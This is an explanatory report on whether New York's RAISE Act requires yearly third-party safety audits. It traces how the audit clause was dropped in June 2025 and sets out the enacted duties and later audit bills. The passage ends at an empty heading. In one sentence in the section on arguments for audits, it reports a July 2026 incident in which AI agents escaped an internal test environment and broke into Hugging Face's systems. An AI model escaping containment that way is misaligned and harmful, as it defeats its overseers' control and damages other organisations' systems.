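# Does New York's RAISE Act require third-party safety audits?

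## The claim, the law and how a New York bill changes

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act does not require AI companies to undergo an independent audit every year, contrary to a common claim. Early drafts included that requirement, but legislators removed it in June 2025, three days before the bill passed, and the 2026 rewrite did not restore it.

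The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine has made the claim too. Its alert *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), published the month the act was signed, says that large developers have to hire an outside auditor every year to check their safety plans. Checking the claim requires a definition of an audit. It also requires some knowledge of how New York makes laws, because the state has published several texts of the RAISE Act and only one of them is the law that takes effect in January.

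### What the Act is for and whom it covers

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. On the day it passed, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, drew an analogy to seatbelts and airbags, saying no parent would put a child in a car without them. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' announcement of the signing, describes the Act as a new floor for AI safety that requires the largest developers to write basic protocols for severe risks.

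The 2026 text from the New York State Legislature defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

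Few companies fall under the Act. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained one or started to. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A business that only buys access to someone else's model is outside these definitions, so the phrase "AI companies" overstates the Act's reach. The model must also have some connection with New York, and academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities is exempt.

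*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's study for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the Act with the California and Illinois laws on frontier AI and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### What counts as an audit

Here, a third-party audit means a legally required check in which an outside body examines whether a developer has met its legal duties and produces a report. The bill that Bores introduced in March 2025 required such an audit every year. Three other arrangements are similar enough to be confused with it.

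One kind of third-party review is an outside assessment that a developer chooses to commission. A company might hire a specialist firm to test whether a new model gives useful help with building a biological weapon. The specialists are independent and may write a report, but they study the model and its safeguards and may never consider whether the company has obeyed a statute. The enacted law requires large frontier developers to disclose information about such work. They must cover the use of third parties in their published safety plans, and the report they publish with each new or substantially modified model must say how far outside evaluators were involved.

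A developer's own annual review is easier to distinguish from a third-party audit, since no outsider takes part. The enacted law requires a large frontier developer to review its safety plan at least once a year and update it where appropriate. The drafters of the original bill treated the review and the audit as separate requirements. In the New York State Legislature's text of March 2025, the developer's annual review is subdivision 3 of section 1421 and the outside audit is subdivision 4.

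In a state inspection, officials look at a company's records. The March 2025 text let the attorney general see an unredacted copy of a developer's safety plan on request, and the New York State Legislature's amended Senate text of June gave the same right to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine labeled this kind of access "Government Audit". The label makes some sense, since an official reading the plan might well be checking compliance. But the right to request a document doesn't oblige officials to request it or to write up what they find.

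Searching the statute for a keyword will not settle the question, because a word like "assessed" can refer to a charge rather than an evaluation. The enacted law provides that large frontier developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares", meaning that they split the cost of running the state office that administers the Act. "Assessment" is much closer to an audit in the FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal on the website of the U.S. House of Representatives, than anywhere in New York's law. The proposal defines it as a review by a licensed outside body of whether a developer's safety framework and practices are adequate.

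### From introduction to chapter amendment

Both chambers of New York's legislature must pass identical versions of a bill (New York State Assembly newsletter, 2026), so sponsors usually introduce the same text in each chamber under separate numbers. The RAISE Act was A6453 in the Assembly and S6953 in the Senate.

When a committee amends a New York bill, the legislature reprints the whole text and adds a letter to the end of the bill's number. The first amended version is the A print, the next is the B print, and so on. A budget bill from the New York State Legislature (2026) is numbered S9005-C because the Senate's finance committee amended it three times. In the Assembly's A6453-A, only the last letter identifies the print. Each print replaces the one before it, but the earlier texts remain available. The legislative tracker Open States still lists three texts for each RAISE bill, and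 a reader who opens the wrong one will find an audit clause that was in the bill but never became law.

Open States' *A 6453* (2025) dates the Assembly's A print to 16 May, and its *S 6953* (2025) dates the Senate's to 3 June. Both chambers issued B prints on 9 June, so their texts matched again.

On 12 June the Senate passed S6953-B, and the Assembly passed that bill in place of its own A6453-B. This routine substitution leaves a single document for the governor. The transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026) records the standard wording, in which a senator moves to take an Assembly bill and "substitute it for the identical Senate Bill".

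After a New York bill passes, the legislature delivers it to the governor separately, often much later. The RAISE Act waited almost six months. The governor then has ten days to act, not counting Sundays, according to NYSAC (2026), the association of the state's counties. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, adds that the limit is thirty days when the legislature is out of session. The ten-day limit seems to have applied to the RAISE Act, which was delivered on 9 December. Ten days from then, leaving out the one Sunday, gives 20 December, the deadline that Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December.

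A signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. A chapter amendment is a second law that changes the bill soon after it is signed, on terms the governor and the legislature have already agreed on. According to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Hochul has often signed bills instead of vetoing them on the condition that lawmakers promptly make the changes she wants.

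The table shows the whole sequence. The later dates come from two more bill trackers, BillTrack50 (2025) and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and from the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Bores introduces A6453 in the Assembly | Open States |
| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces S6953 in the Senate | Open States |
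| 16 May 2025 | Assembly A print | Open States |
| 3 June 2025 | Senate A print | Open States |
| 9 June 2025 | B prints in both chambers | Open States |
| 12 June 2025 | Both chambers pass S6953-B | Open States |
| 9 December 2025 | Delivery to the governor | Open States |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs, with approval memorandum 76 | BillTrack50 |
| 6 January 2026 | Introduction of the chapter amendment, S8828/A9449 (first Senate action 8 January) | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; BillSponsor |
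| 28 January 2026 | Senate passes S8828 | BillSponsor |
| 11 March 2026 | Assembly passes S8828 | BillSponsor |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs S8828 as chapter 96 of 2026 | BillSponsor |
| 1 January 2027 | The Act takes effect | New York State Legislature |

### The December 2025 agreement

In the memorandum that accompanied her signature, Hochul wrote that the bill, as it reached her, would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Two people who had seen her edits told Lapowsky that she first proposed to replace the entire text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, the frontier AI law that California had enacted that September, and one of them summed up her message as "Take it or leave it."

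City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that, after what looked like a stalemate, legislators accepted California's text as the base and negotiated some of their own provisions back in. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with fifteen days in California. Their safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how they handle various risks, and a new state office would oversee them with broader authority than California's law provides.

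The sponsors also gave up the bill's original test for which companies it covered. That test was based on spending on computing power and would have included heavily funded developers with little revenue. The agreement replaced it with the $500 million revenue threshold. It also dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it reduced the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level: a first violation would cost up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

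Neither journalist mentions audits in describing what the two sides fought over. Reporters choose what to include, so this omission would not prove much by itself, but it is consistent with the dates. By December the audit clause had been out of the bill for six months, so the governor had no audit requirement left to negotiate away.

### Two texts at once

Hochul signed the B print, the only text that both chambers had passed, on 19 December. The version she had agreed with the legislature was not yet law, and its sponsors did not introduce it as a bill until January. For the fourteen weeks after the signing, the signed and agreed texts differed, and commentators could describe either one as the RAISE Act.

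On 23 December Berman and Oberfield wrote that the law would be enforceable ninety days after signing, as the B print provided, while Andrews gave the date as 1 January 2027, as in the agreement. Some lawyers warned their clients about the difference between the two versions. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, explained that the statute "as literally enacted" still used the computing-cost thresholds, but analysed the agreed version because companies would have to follow that one. Schwartz (2026), in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, noted that the agreed revisions were not part of the enacted text as of 5 January. Neither version contained an audit requirement, so the confusion between them does not support the audit claim.

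The chapter amendment closed the gap on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes it as changing three things, the definition of a large developer, the penalties and the start date, while leaving the core transparency rules largely intact. Formally, though, the legislature repealed the whole article that the B print had created and enacted a new one under the same name, so anyone checking what the Act requires has to read the 2026 text.

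Under the B print, the Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment that replaced the B print and moved the effective date to 2027, so on paper the B print was in force for about a week.

As of early December 2026, the duties in the new article have not begun. The state is still preparing to administer and enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT, the Department of Financial Services unit that administers the Act, opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement team and said that hiring was under way. Large frontier developers have until 1 January to register.

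## What the successive drafts said about audits

The original RAISE bill had a fairly detailed audit requirement in subdivision 4 of section 1421. The March 2025 text is still on the New York State Senate's website.

### The clause of March 2025

A company had to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", starting on the day the Act took effect or ninety days after the company first qualified as a large developer, whichever was later. The clause set no deadline for the first report.

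The developer had to give the auditor whatever unredacted material the audit required. The public would see the safety and security protocol, the developer's written safety plan, only after the developer had removed trade secrets and other sensitive passages.

The auditor then had to write a report with four parts:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply
- any instances of noncompliance the auditor had found, with recommendations for doing better
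- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it chose and empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer had to keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. It also had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general, who could ask for the unredacted one.

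With each annual audit report, the developer had to tell the attorney general how much it had spent in total on computing to train its frontier models. The bill capped fines for violating section 1421, which included failing to hire an auditor, at 5 percent of that total for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. For a company that had spent $100 million, the minimum for coverage, the caps would have been $5 million and $15 million.

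### What the auditor would have examined

The clause required an audit of compliance with section 1421, but the auditor would not have had to test a model or certify it as safe. Much of the work would have been checking records to see whether the developer had published its protocol, reviewed it that year, kept its test results, and reported safety incidents within 72 hours.

Section 1421 required "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and barred developers from deploying a model that would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through crimes that a model committed with little human involvement. If a company had released a model after its own tests showed that the model gave substantial help with making a pathogen, an auditor could hardly have assessed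 compliance without judging whether the safeguards were appropriate and the risk reasonable. The audit would therefore have covered safety to some extent, though mostly by reviewing the developer's own evidence.

The bill required each protocol to be specific enough for the developer "or a third party to readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it.

The bill's protections for employees who report dangers were in a separate section, 1422, so they were outside the audit's scope. They might still have helped the auditor, because section 1422 defined "employee" to include contractors who assess the risk of critical harm for a developer. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *The RAISE Act* (20 May 2025), Bores said the protection covered the third party as well as the company's own workers.

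The clause did not require auditors to hold any license or qualification. Its only standard was that audits be "consistent with best practices", which it did not define. Developers would choose their own auditors, but the clause had no rule on conflicts of interest beyond the words "independent" and "third party".

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised that last problem with Bores, saying that organizations that test AI models, such as Apollo Research and METR, get access only as long as the companies allow it, and are careful in public for fear of losing it. Bores agreed that the risk was real but did not want to legislate on it in advance. He compared the audits to SOC 2, a security review that technology companies commission from outside firms, and pointed out that every company the bill covered already demanded SOC 2 reports from its own suppliers. The comparison is a reply to the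 complaint that outside audits would be an unfamiliar burden, but it does less to address the concern about independence, because in a SOC 2 audit, too, the company under review picks the reviewer.

### The A and B prints

The A print left the audit clause almost intact. A New York State Senate file labeled "original" is actually the Senate's A print, with "S. 6953--A" at the top of its pages.

That version required developers to send the redacted audit report to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. Either office could request a fuller copy, redacted only where federal law required it. The bill no longer required a yearly filing of computing costs, probably because fixed maximum fines had replaced percentage-based ones. It kept the duty to hire an auditor, the four-part report and the lead auditor's signature.

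The B print, six days later, dropped the clause. In New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), subdivision 4 of section 1421 covers reporting safety incidents, and the bill does not contain the word "audit". The section on employees is also gone, and section 1422 now covers violations.

| Provision | March 2025 text | Senate A print | B print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
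| Who receives the redacted audit report | Attorney general | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | No report |
| Protections for employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer's own annual review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test records that third parties could use to repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine under section 1421, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |

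A quick reader could still mistake two provisions in the B print for an audit duty. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". This record-keeping rule did not require developers to give the records to anyone, or require anyone to repeat the tests. The B print also kept the rule that a large developer "shall conduct an annual review" of its own protocol. The March text had included both provisions as duties separate from its audit clause.

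A third, odder phrase in the B print required the protocol to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the Act, although the B print placed no duties on third parties. This phrase replaced the earlier requirement that a third party be able to check whether the developer had followed its protocol, so the mention of a third party is probably left over from the audit scheme.

In *RTFB*, a June 2025 post, the blogger thezvi went through the passed bill one provision at a time and found no audit requirement. The duties listed in the post included a safety plan, a yearly review by the company and prompt incident reports. A commenter regretted that version B lacked the whistleblower protections in version A.

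### Why legislators dropped it

Less than three weeks before the B print, Bores defended the clause. "Third party audits, I think, are really core to the bill," he told The Cognitive Revolution. He said the bill was "largely letting the companies grade their own homework", and that the only two checks on this were the audit and the legal standard of reasonableness. Under that standard, a company could not get away with a plan that ignored safety. He worried that a company under pressure from quarterly profits, or a couple of months behind a rival, would skip a test it had promised to run. He also cited precedents for outside audits in the companies' voluntary commitments, the work of California's expert commission on AI and the European Union's rules.

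Labenz asked whether a softer bill focused on making companies publish a plan might be an acceptable compromise. Bores replied that the current text was already the compromise and that the audits and the whistleblower protections were both needed. The B print contained neither the audits nor the whistleblower protections.

By then, opponents had singled out the audits. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a joint letter with groups including Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, cited section 1421(4) and called such requirements barriers to entry for "upstart model developers". On 29 May, venture capitalists wrote to the leaders of both chambers. Their letter, reproduced in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), called the supply of qualified AI auditors "nascent at best". The investors predicted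 bottlenecks in development and feared that an unproven auditing industry would gain "immense power to dictate product development". They asked the legislature to reconsider the bill's auditing and liability provisions.

The Consumer Technology Association, the trade group behind the CES technology show, objected on similar grounds. Its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) argued, under the heading "Unworkable Third-Party Audits", that there was no adequate industry of auditors to hire and no agreement on the standards they should meet. The memorandum is dated 9 June and addresses the A prints, so it opposed a clause that the B prints of the same day no longer contained.

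Some of these objections do not match the bill's text. The audit requirement applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models. Bores estimated that there were fewer than ten such companies, or perhaps slightly more, and few startups would have been among them. The clause also did not require an auditor's approval before a release, so the bottleneck the investors described would have had to arise indirectly, for instance if a company held back a model for fear of a bad report.

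The shortage of auditors was a better argument. A developer already over the threshold would have had to hire an auditor as soon as the Act took effect, and would have risked a fine if it could not. The organizations that Labenz named tested models rather than auditing compliance. An instruction to follow best practices is also little help when those practices are not yet settled.

The B print offers some circumstantial evidence that these arguments persuaded the sponsors. The investors had complained about auditing and liability together, and the B print dropped the audit clause and narrowed developers' liability. Under the A print, a developer could be responsible for harm that someone else inflicted with its model if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the B print, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other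 person's conduct had to be foreseeable, and reasonable precautions had to have been capable of preventing or reducing it. The B print also ruled out private lawsuits under the Act. These changes are consistent with a package of concessions to industry, but they don't show who asked for the audit clause to be removed or why the sponsors agreed.

The sponsors' later statements don't explain why the audits were removed either. In November 2025, Bores described the drafting in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025). He had sent drafts to the major developers in August and December 2024 and received "red lines", or marked-up changes, each time. More red lines followed publication in March, and the sponsors amended the bill in May and again in June. He did not say which changes the companies had requested. He had told the podcast in May that he had accepted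 perhaps 90 percent of what industry sent him, which makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that industry asked for the audits to be removed.

Neither sponsor appears to have explained in public why the audit duty was dropped. The closest thing to a contemporary explanation comes from an observer, MultiState. Its *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), published in the week after the vote, reported that recent amendments had removed two of the bill's four key requirements. It wrote that the audit duty had "raised concerns regarding costs and effectiveness", but did not name the people who had raised them or attribute the decision to them. It quoted Bores's view that existing New York labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct addressed by the whistleblower section, but gave no comparable reason from him for dropping the audits.

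MultiState also noted that the timing was awkward, because California's working group on frontier AI published its final report recommending third-party audits that same week.

Much of the lobbying that drew most attention in 2025 came after the clause was removed, so it is weaker evidence than it might seem that lobbying caused the removal. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google advertisements against the Act began in late June, after the vote, and its Facebook campaign ran from the start of June to early August. Some lobbying came earlier. thezvi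 wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had circulated a memo against the bill before it passed and had reportedly called legislators.

The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source developers and researchers, attacked the bill's liability rules, paperwork and effect on open models in a letter to the legislature's leaders on 10 June. The letter did not mention audits. It came a day after the B print, so the Alliance may have known that the audit clause was gone, or audits may never have been its main concern.

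The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly credits the 2026 amendment with dropping the audit requirement and bringing New York into line with California's frontier AI law, which has no audit mandate. The requirement was already missing from the text that passed in June 2025, three months before California enacted its law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* more accurately places the audits in the bill "as introduced" and notes that they did not reach the final law in either state. MultiState expects AI safety advocates to try again.

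The prints show that the deletion happened in the Senate between 3 and 9 June 2025, but they contain no drafters' notes explaining it. The 2026 text has superseded them, so they don't show what the law requires now.

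## What the enacted law requires

The text that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is chapter 96 of 2026. Hochul signed the Senate bill, S8828, and the New York State Assembly (2026) printed the same wording as A9449. The word "audit" does not appear in it, but a statute can require an audit under another name, so the duties are worth checking one by one.

### The main duties

| Duty | Who owes it | When |
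|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| Review the framework and update it as appropriate | Large frontier developers | At least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | No later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Report critical safety incidents to the Office | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours |
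| Send the Office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the Office's costs | Large frontier developers | Before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, with renewal every two years or sooner if the details change |

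The frontier AI framework is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

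The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for four violations: not publishing or sending a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, not reporting an incident, and not complying with its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Office can separately fine a company $1,000 for each day that its disclosure statement is missing or contains false information. Private parties cannot sue under the Act.

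None of the duties in the table requires an outsider to check compliance. The quarterly summaries come closest to continuous supervision, but the developer writes them about its own assessments. The Office must review the incident reports that developers submit. The article has no equivalent of the March 2025 clause that let the attorney general see an unredacted safety plan on request, although developers must keep any redacted information for five years.

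Most of this wording comes from California's SB 53, which Hochul's edits copied almost word for word, as Axios also reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). When the sponsors announced the signing, the New York State Senate page listed New York's additions, including fees on developers and a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The list did not include a yearly outside audit. The sponsors would very likely have included one if they had won it, because they were advertising every protection that went beyond California's.

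### The two provisions on outside assessors

The enacted law mentions outside assessors in two places, and anyone who wants to find an audit duty in it has to start there.

Under section 1421(1)(e), which is in the list of subjects that the framework must cover, a large frontier developer must describe how it handles "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its mitigations. Under section 1421(3)(b)(iii), which is in the rules on transparency reports, a large frontier developer releasing a new or substantially modified model must summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Both provisions were added with the California text and were not in the B print.

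The framework provision is open to two readings. The narrower reading is that it only requires disclosure. The provision uses the verb "describes", and a company can describe how it handles outside assessment by saying that it rarely or never uses it. The transparency report fits this reading well, since the extent of an outside assessor's involvement can be zero. The bill's history also supports it. In 2025 the legislature removed a clause requiring developers to "annually retain a third party", so drafters who wanted to restore a duty to hire someone could have copied that wording.

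On the stricter reading, the provision presupposes that the developer uses third parties at least sometimes. Other items in the list support this reading, such as those on securing unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output) and responding to critical safety incidents. A framework stating that the company did not respond to incidents would plainly be defective, and one could argue that a framework ruling out third parties is defective for the same reason. The drafters also marked a feature as optional in the item on capability thresholds, which "may include" several tiers, but used no such phrase in the item on third parties.

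The narrower reading seems to me to fit the text better, but no one can be sure until a New York court applies the law, which has not yet taken effect.

Even on the stricter reading, the Act does not require a yearly independent audit. Suppose a developer pays a specialist firm to spend a week testing whether one model helps with making a pathogen, and describes the arrangement in its framework. The developer has then used a third party to assess catastrophic risk. The provision sets no interval, so the firm need not return the next year. The only yearly duty in section 1421 is the developer's own review of its framework. The article doesn't define "third party" or set any rules on conflicts of interest. The firm would not have to check whether the developer had obeyed the Act, or to write a report.

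The transparency report is public, but the developer writes it too. A company that releases no new or substantially modified model in a given year has no new report to publish.

The law's definition of "deploying" a model makes outside testing easier but does not require it. The definition excludes giving a third party access mainly for evaluation, so a developer can let an outside laboratory test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

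### A developer that has never hired an assessor

Take a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has trained a frontier model and has never hired an outside assessor.

The March 2025 draft covered companies based on their spending on computing, not their revenue. If this developer had spent $200 million on computing to train its frontier models, the draft would have covered it. It would have had to hire an auditor by the day the Act took effect, or within ninety days of qualifying if that came later. The auditor would have examined its compliance and written a signed report, and the developer would have published a redacted copy and sent it to the attorney general. Refusing to hire an auditor could have brought a fine of up to 5 percent of its computing spending ($10 million) for a first violation and up to 15 percent ($30 million) for later ones.

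Under the enacted law, its $600 million in revenue makes the company a large frontier developer. It must register, pay its share of the Office's costs and publish a framework. On the narrower reading of the third-party provision, the company can comply by explaining in its framework that its own staff assess catastrophic risk and that it does not currently use outsiders. Its transparency report for its next model must also disclose that no third-party evaluators were involved, which may be embarrassing.

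On the stricter reading, the attorney general could argue that the framework is not a "compliant document" and seek up to $1 million. The company could fix the problem by arranging some outside assessment and describing it, but it still wouldn't need an annual auditor.

If the company promises in its framework that an independent laboratory will review every new model before release, and then releases one without the review, it violates the law, because large frontier developers must comply with their own frameworks. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million. If the company also skipped the review for its next two models, and a court counted each release as a separate violation, the maximum total would be $7 million. The company could commit a further violation by claiming in its transparency report that the review had taken place, unless it made the statement in good faith and the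 statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

This is the closest the enacted law comes to compelling outside review, and it depends on what the developer chose to write in its framework. The developer can also delete the promise before the release, and if it publishes the new framework with a justification within thirty days, it no longer has a commitment to break. The penalty section gives developers a reason not to promise outside review, because doing so creates a legal risk that they can avoid by promising nothing. Public embarrassment and pressure from customers may still encourage them to make the promise.

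### What the Office could require by regulation

Section 1429 lets the Office adopt rules "as needed" to implement the article. It also lets the Office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". The examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and frameworks sent to the Office.

These powers would probably support a rule requiring developers to disclose more about outside assessment. The Office might require a developer to name its evaluators, state how long they had with the model, or explain why it used none. A rule requiring every large developer to hire an auditor each year would be much harder to defend, because an agency can make rules only within the authority a statute gives it, and the extra authority here concerns reporting and publishing information. A supporter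 of audits could point out that the examples are "including but not limited to", and could call an audit report a kind of information. But a developer would have to hire someone to produce that report, and section 1429 doesn't mention hiring anyone.

The Office does not appear to have tried to require audits. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the Office had just made its first full-time appointment. Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which suggests she expects more rules of some kind. The published accounts of the Office's work since then mention no proposed rule on audits. From January 2028 the Office must produce a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the Act, and it could use that report to ask the legislature for an audit requirement.

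### The bill that would add yearly verification

On 15 May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the chapter amendment, Gounardes introduced S10373. The bill would add a section titled "Third party verification", requiring every large frontier developer to engage an outside verifier each year (New York State Senate, 2026).

The verifier's report would assess four things:

- whether the developer had complied with its framework, with any instances of noncompliance
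- where the framework needed more clarity or detail for anyone to judge compliance
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful
- whether its statements to the public or to officials about catastrophic risk, or about its compliance with the framework, were inconsistent with the verifier's findings

Verification under S10373 would be a third-party audit in the sense used here, even though the bill avoids the word, because the law already obliges developers to follow their frameworks. It would be narrower in one respect than the audit proposed in March 2025, whose auditor would almost certainly have had to judge whether a model's risks were reasonable. A verifier under S10373 would mostly check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. Gounardes introduced a companion measure the same day to address weak frameworks. According to Legilist's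 *S 10456* (2026), it would have the Office set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk.

S10373 would regulate independence in more detail than the 2025 clause did. The verifier could not be an affiliate of the developer, and the developer could not make payment depend on the results. Until 2029 the developer could choose its own verifier, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. By 1 July 2028 the Office would have to write rules for accrediting verifiers, based on their expertise in corporate compliance and model safety and their ability to manage conflicts of interest. From 1 January 2029 only accredited verifiers could do the work. The Office could also bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs with frontier developers for some time after leaving the verifier.

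The verifier would have access to unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary. It would publish a summary of its report within sixty days of finishing, and the developer would have fifteen days to link to it. The Office and the attorney general could inspect the full report, which would be exempt from public records requests. Failure to comply would carry the Act's existing penalties of up to $1 million and $3 million.

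| Feature | March 2025 draft | Enacted law | S10373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside check | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the outsider examines | Compliance with section 1421 | Catastrophic risk and mitigations, if the developer uses an outsider | Compliance with the framework, redactions and statements about risk |
| Rules on independence | Only the words "independent" and "third party" | None | No shared financial stakes before 2029, no pay tied to results, accreditation from 2029 |
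| What the public sees | Redacted audit report | Developer's summary of how far evaluators were involved | Verifier's summary of its report |

S10373 is good evidence that the enacted law does not require third-party safety audits. The bill adds a new section and a new ground for penalties, which suggests that it creates a requirement rather than clarifying an existing one. Its author also sponsored the Act in the Senate and knew what the final negotiations had produced. A California State Senate press release is further evidence, since it describes a 2026 Illinois law as the first in the nation to require third-party safety auditors.

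S10373 was referred to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no later action. The legislature adjourned in the first week of June, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). An Assembly companion, A11636, was introduced on 29 July at the request of Assemblymember Jordan Wright. The New York State Assembly's text of the bill matches the Senate's, and FastDemocracy's *A 11636* (2026) shows it in the Science and Technology Committee. Both bills belong to the 2025–2026 session, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them unless the legislature acts by the end of December.

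In late October Gounardes and Wright introduced a broader bill, S10731, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that state-licensed examiners would evaluate these developers' safety practices and risk assessments. The Office could also limit the computing power developers use for training and automated research. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* adds that the bill would require risk assessments every ninety days, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. In early November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee.

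### The case for and against mandatory audits

The main argument for mandatory audits is that regulators otherwise depend on companies for information. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that much of what officials and the public know comes from voluntary disclosures or from employees who risk their careers by speaking up. He wanted examiners with enough technical background that companies could not run "circles around them". He cited the July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside researchers who investigated it had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. The incident fairly illustrates how limited voluntary access can be, and a statutory right to see documents would directly address that problem.

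Opponents can still object, as investors did in 2025, that there are too few qualified auditors. S10373 allows time for accreditation, but the duty to hire a verifier would begin well before 2029, while auditors might still be scarce and before the state had vetted any. Opponents can also object that an audit requirement would make New York's rules differ more from California's. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, welcomed the signed Act because it follows California's law and so reduces the patchwork of state rules. AEI's study argues that lawmakers should start by making developers disclose what they do, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This argument has less force against S10373 than against a detailed safety code, since the verifier would hold each developer to a plan that the developer wrote and can revise.

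## How the claim persisted in commentary

The audit claim persisted for at least seven months after the audit clause was removed. Between June 2025 and January 2026, a technology news site, a think tank and two law firms each wrote that the RAISE Act, or the bill that became it, required outside audits or reviews. Other commentators read the same bill correctly, some within about a week of the vote.

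### Four mistaken accounts

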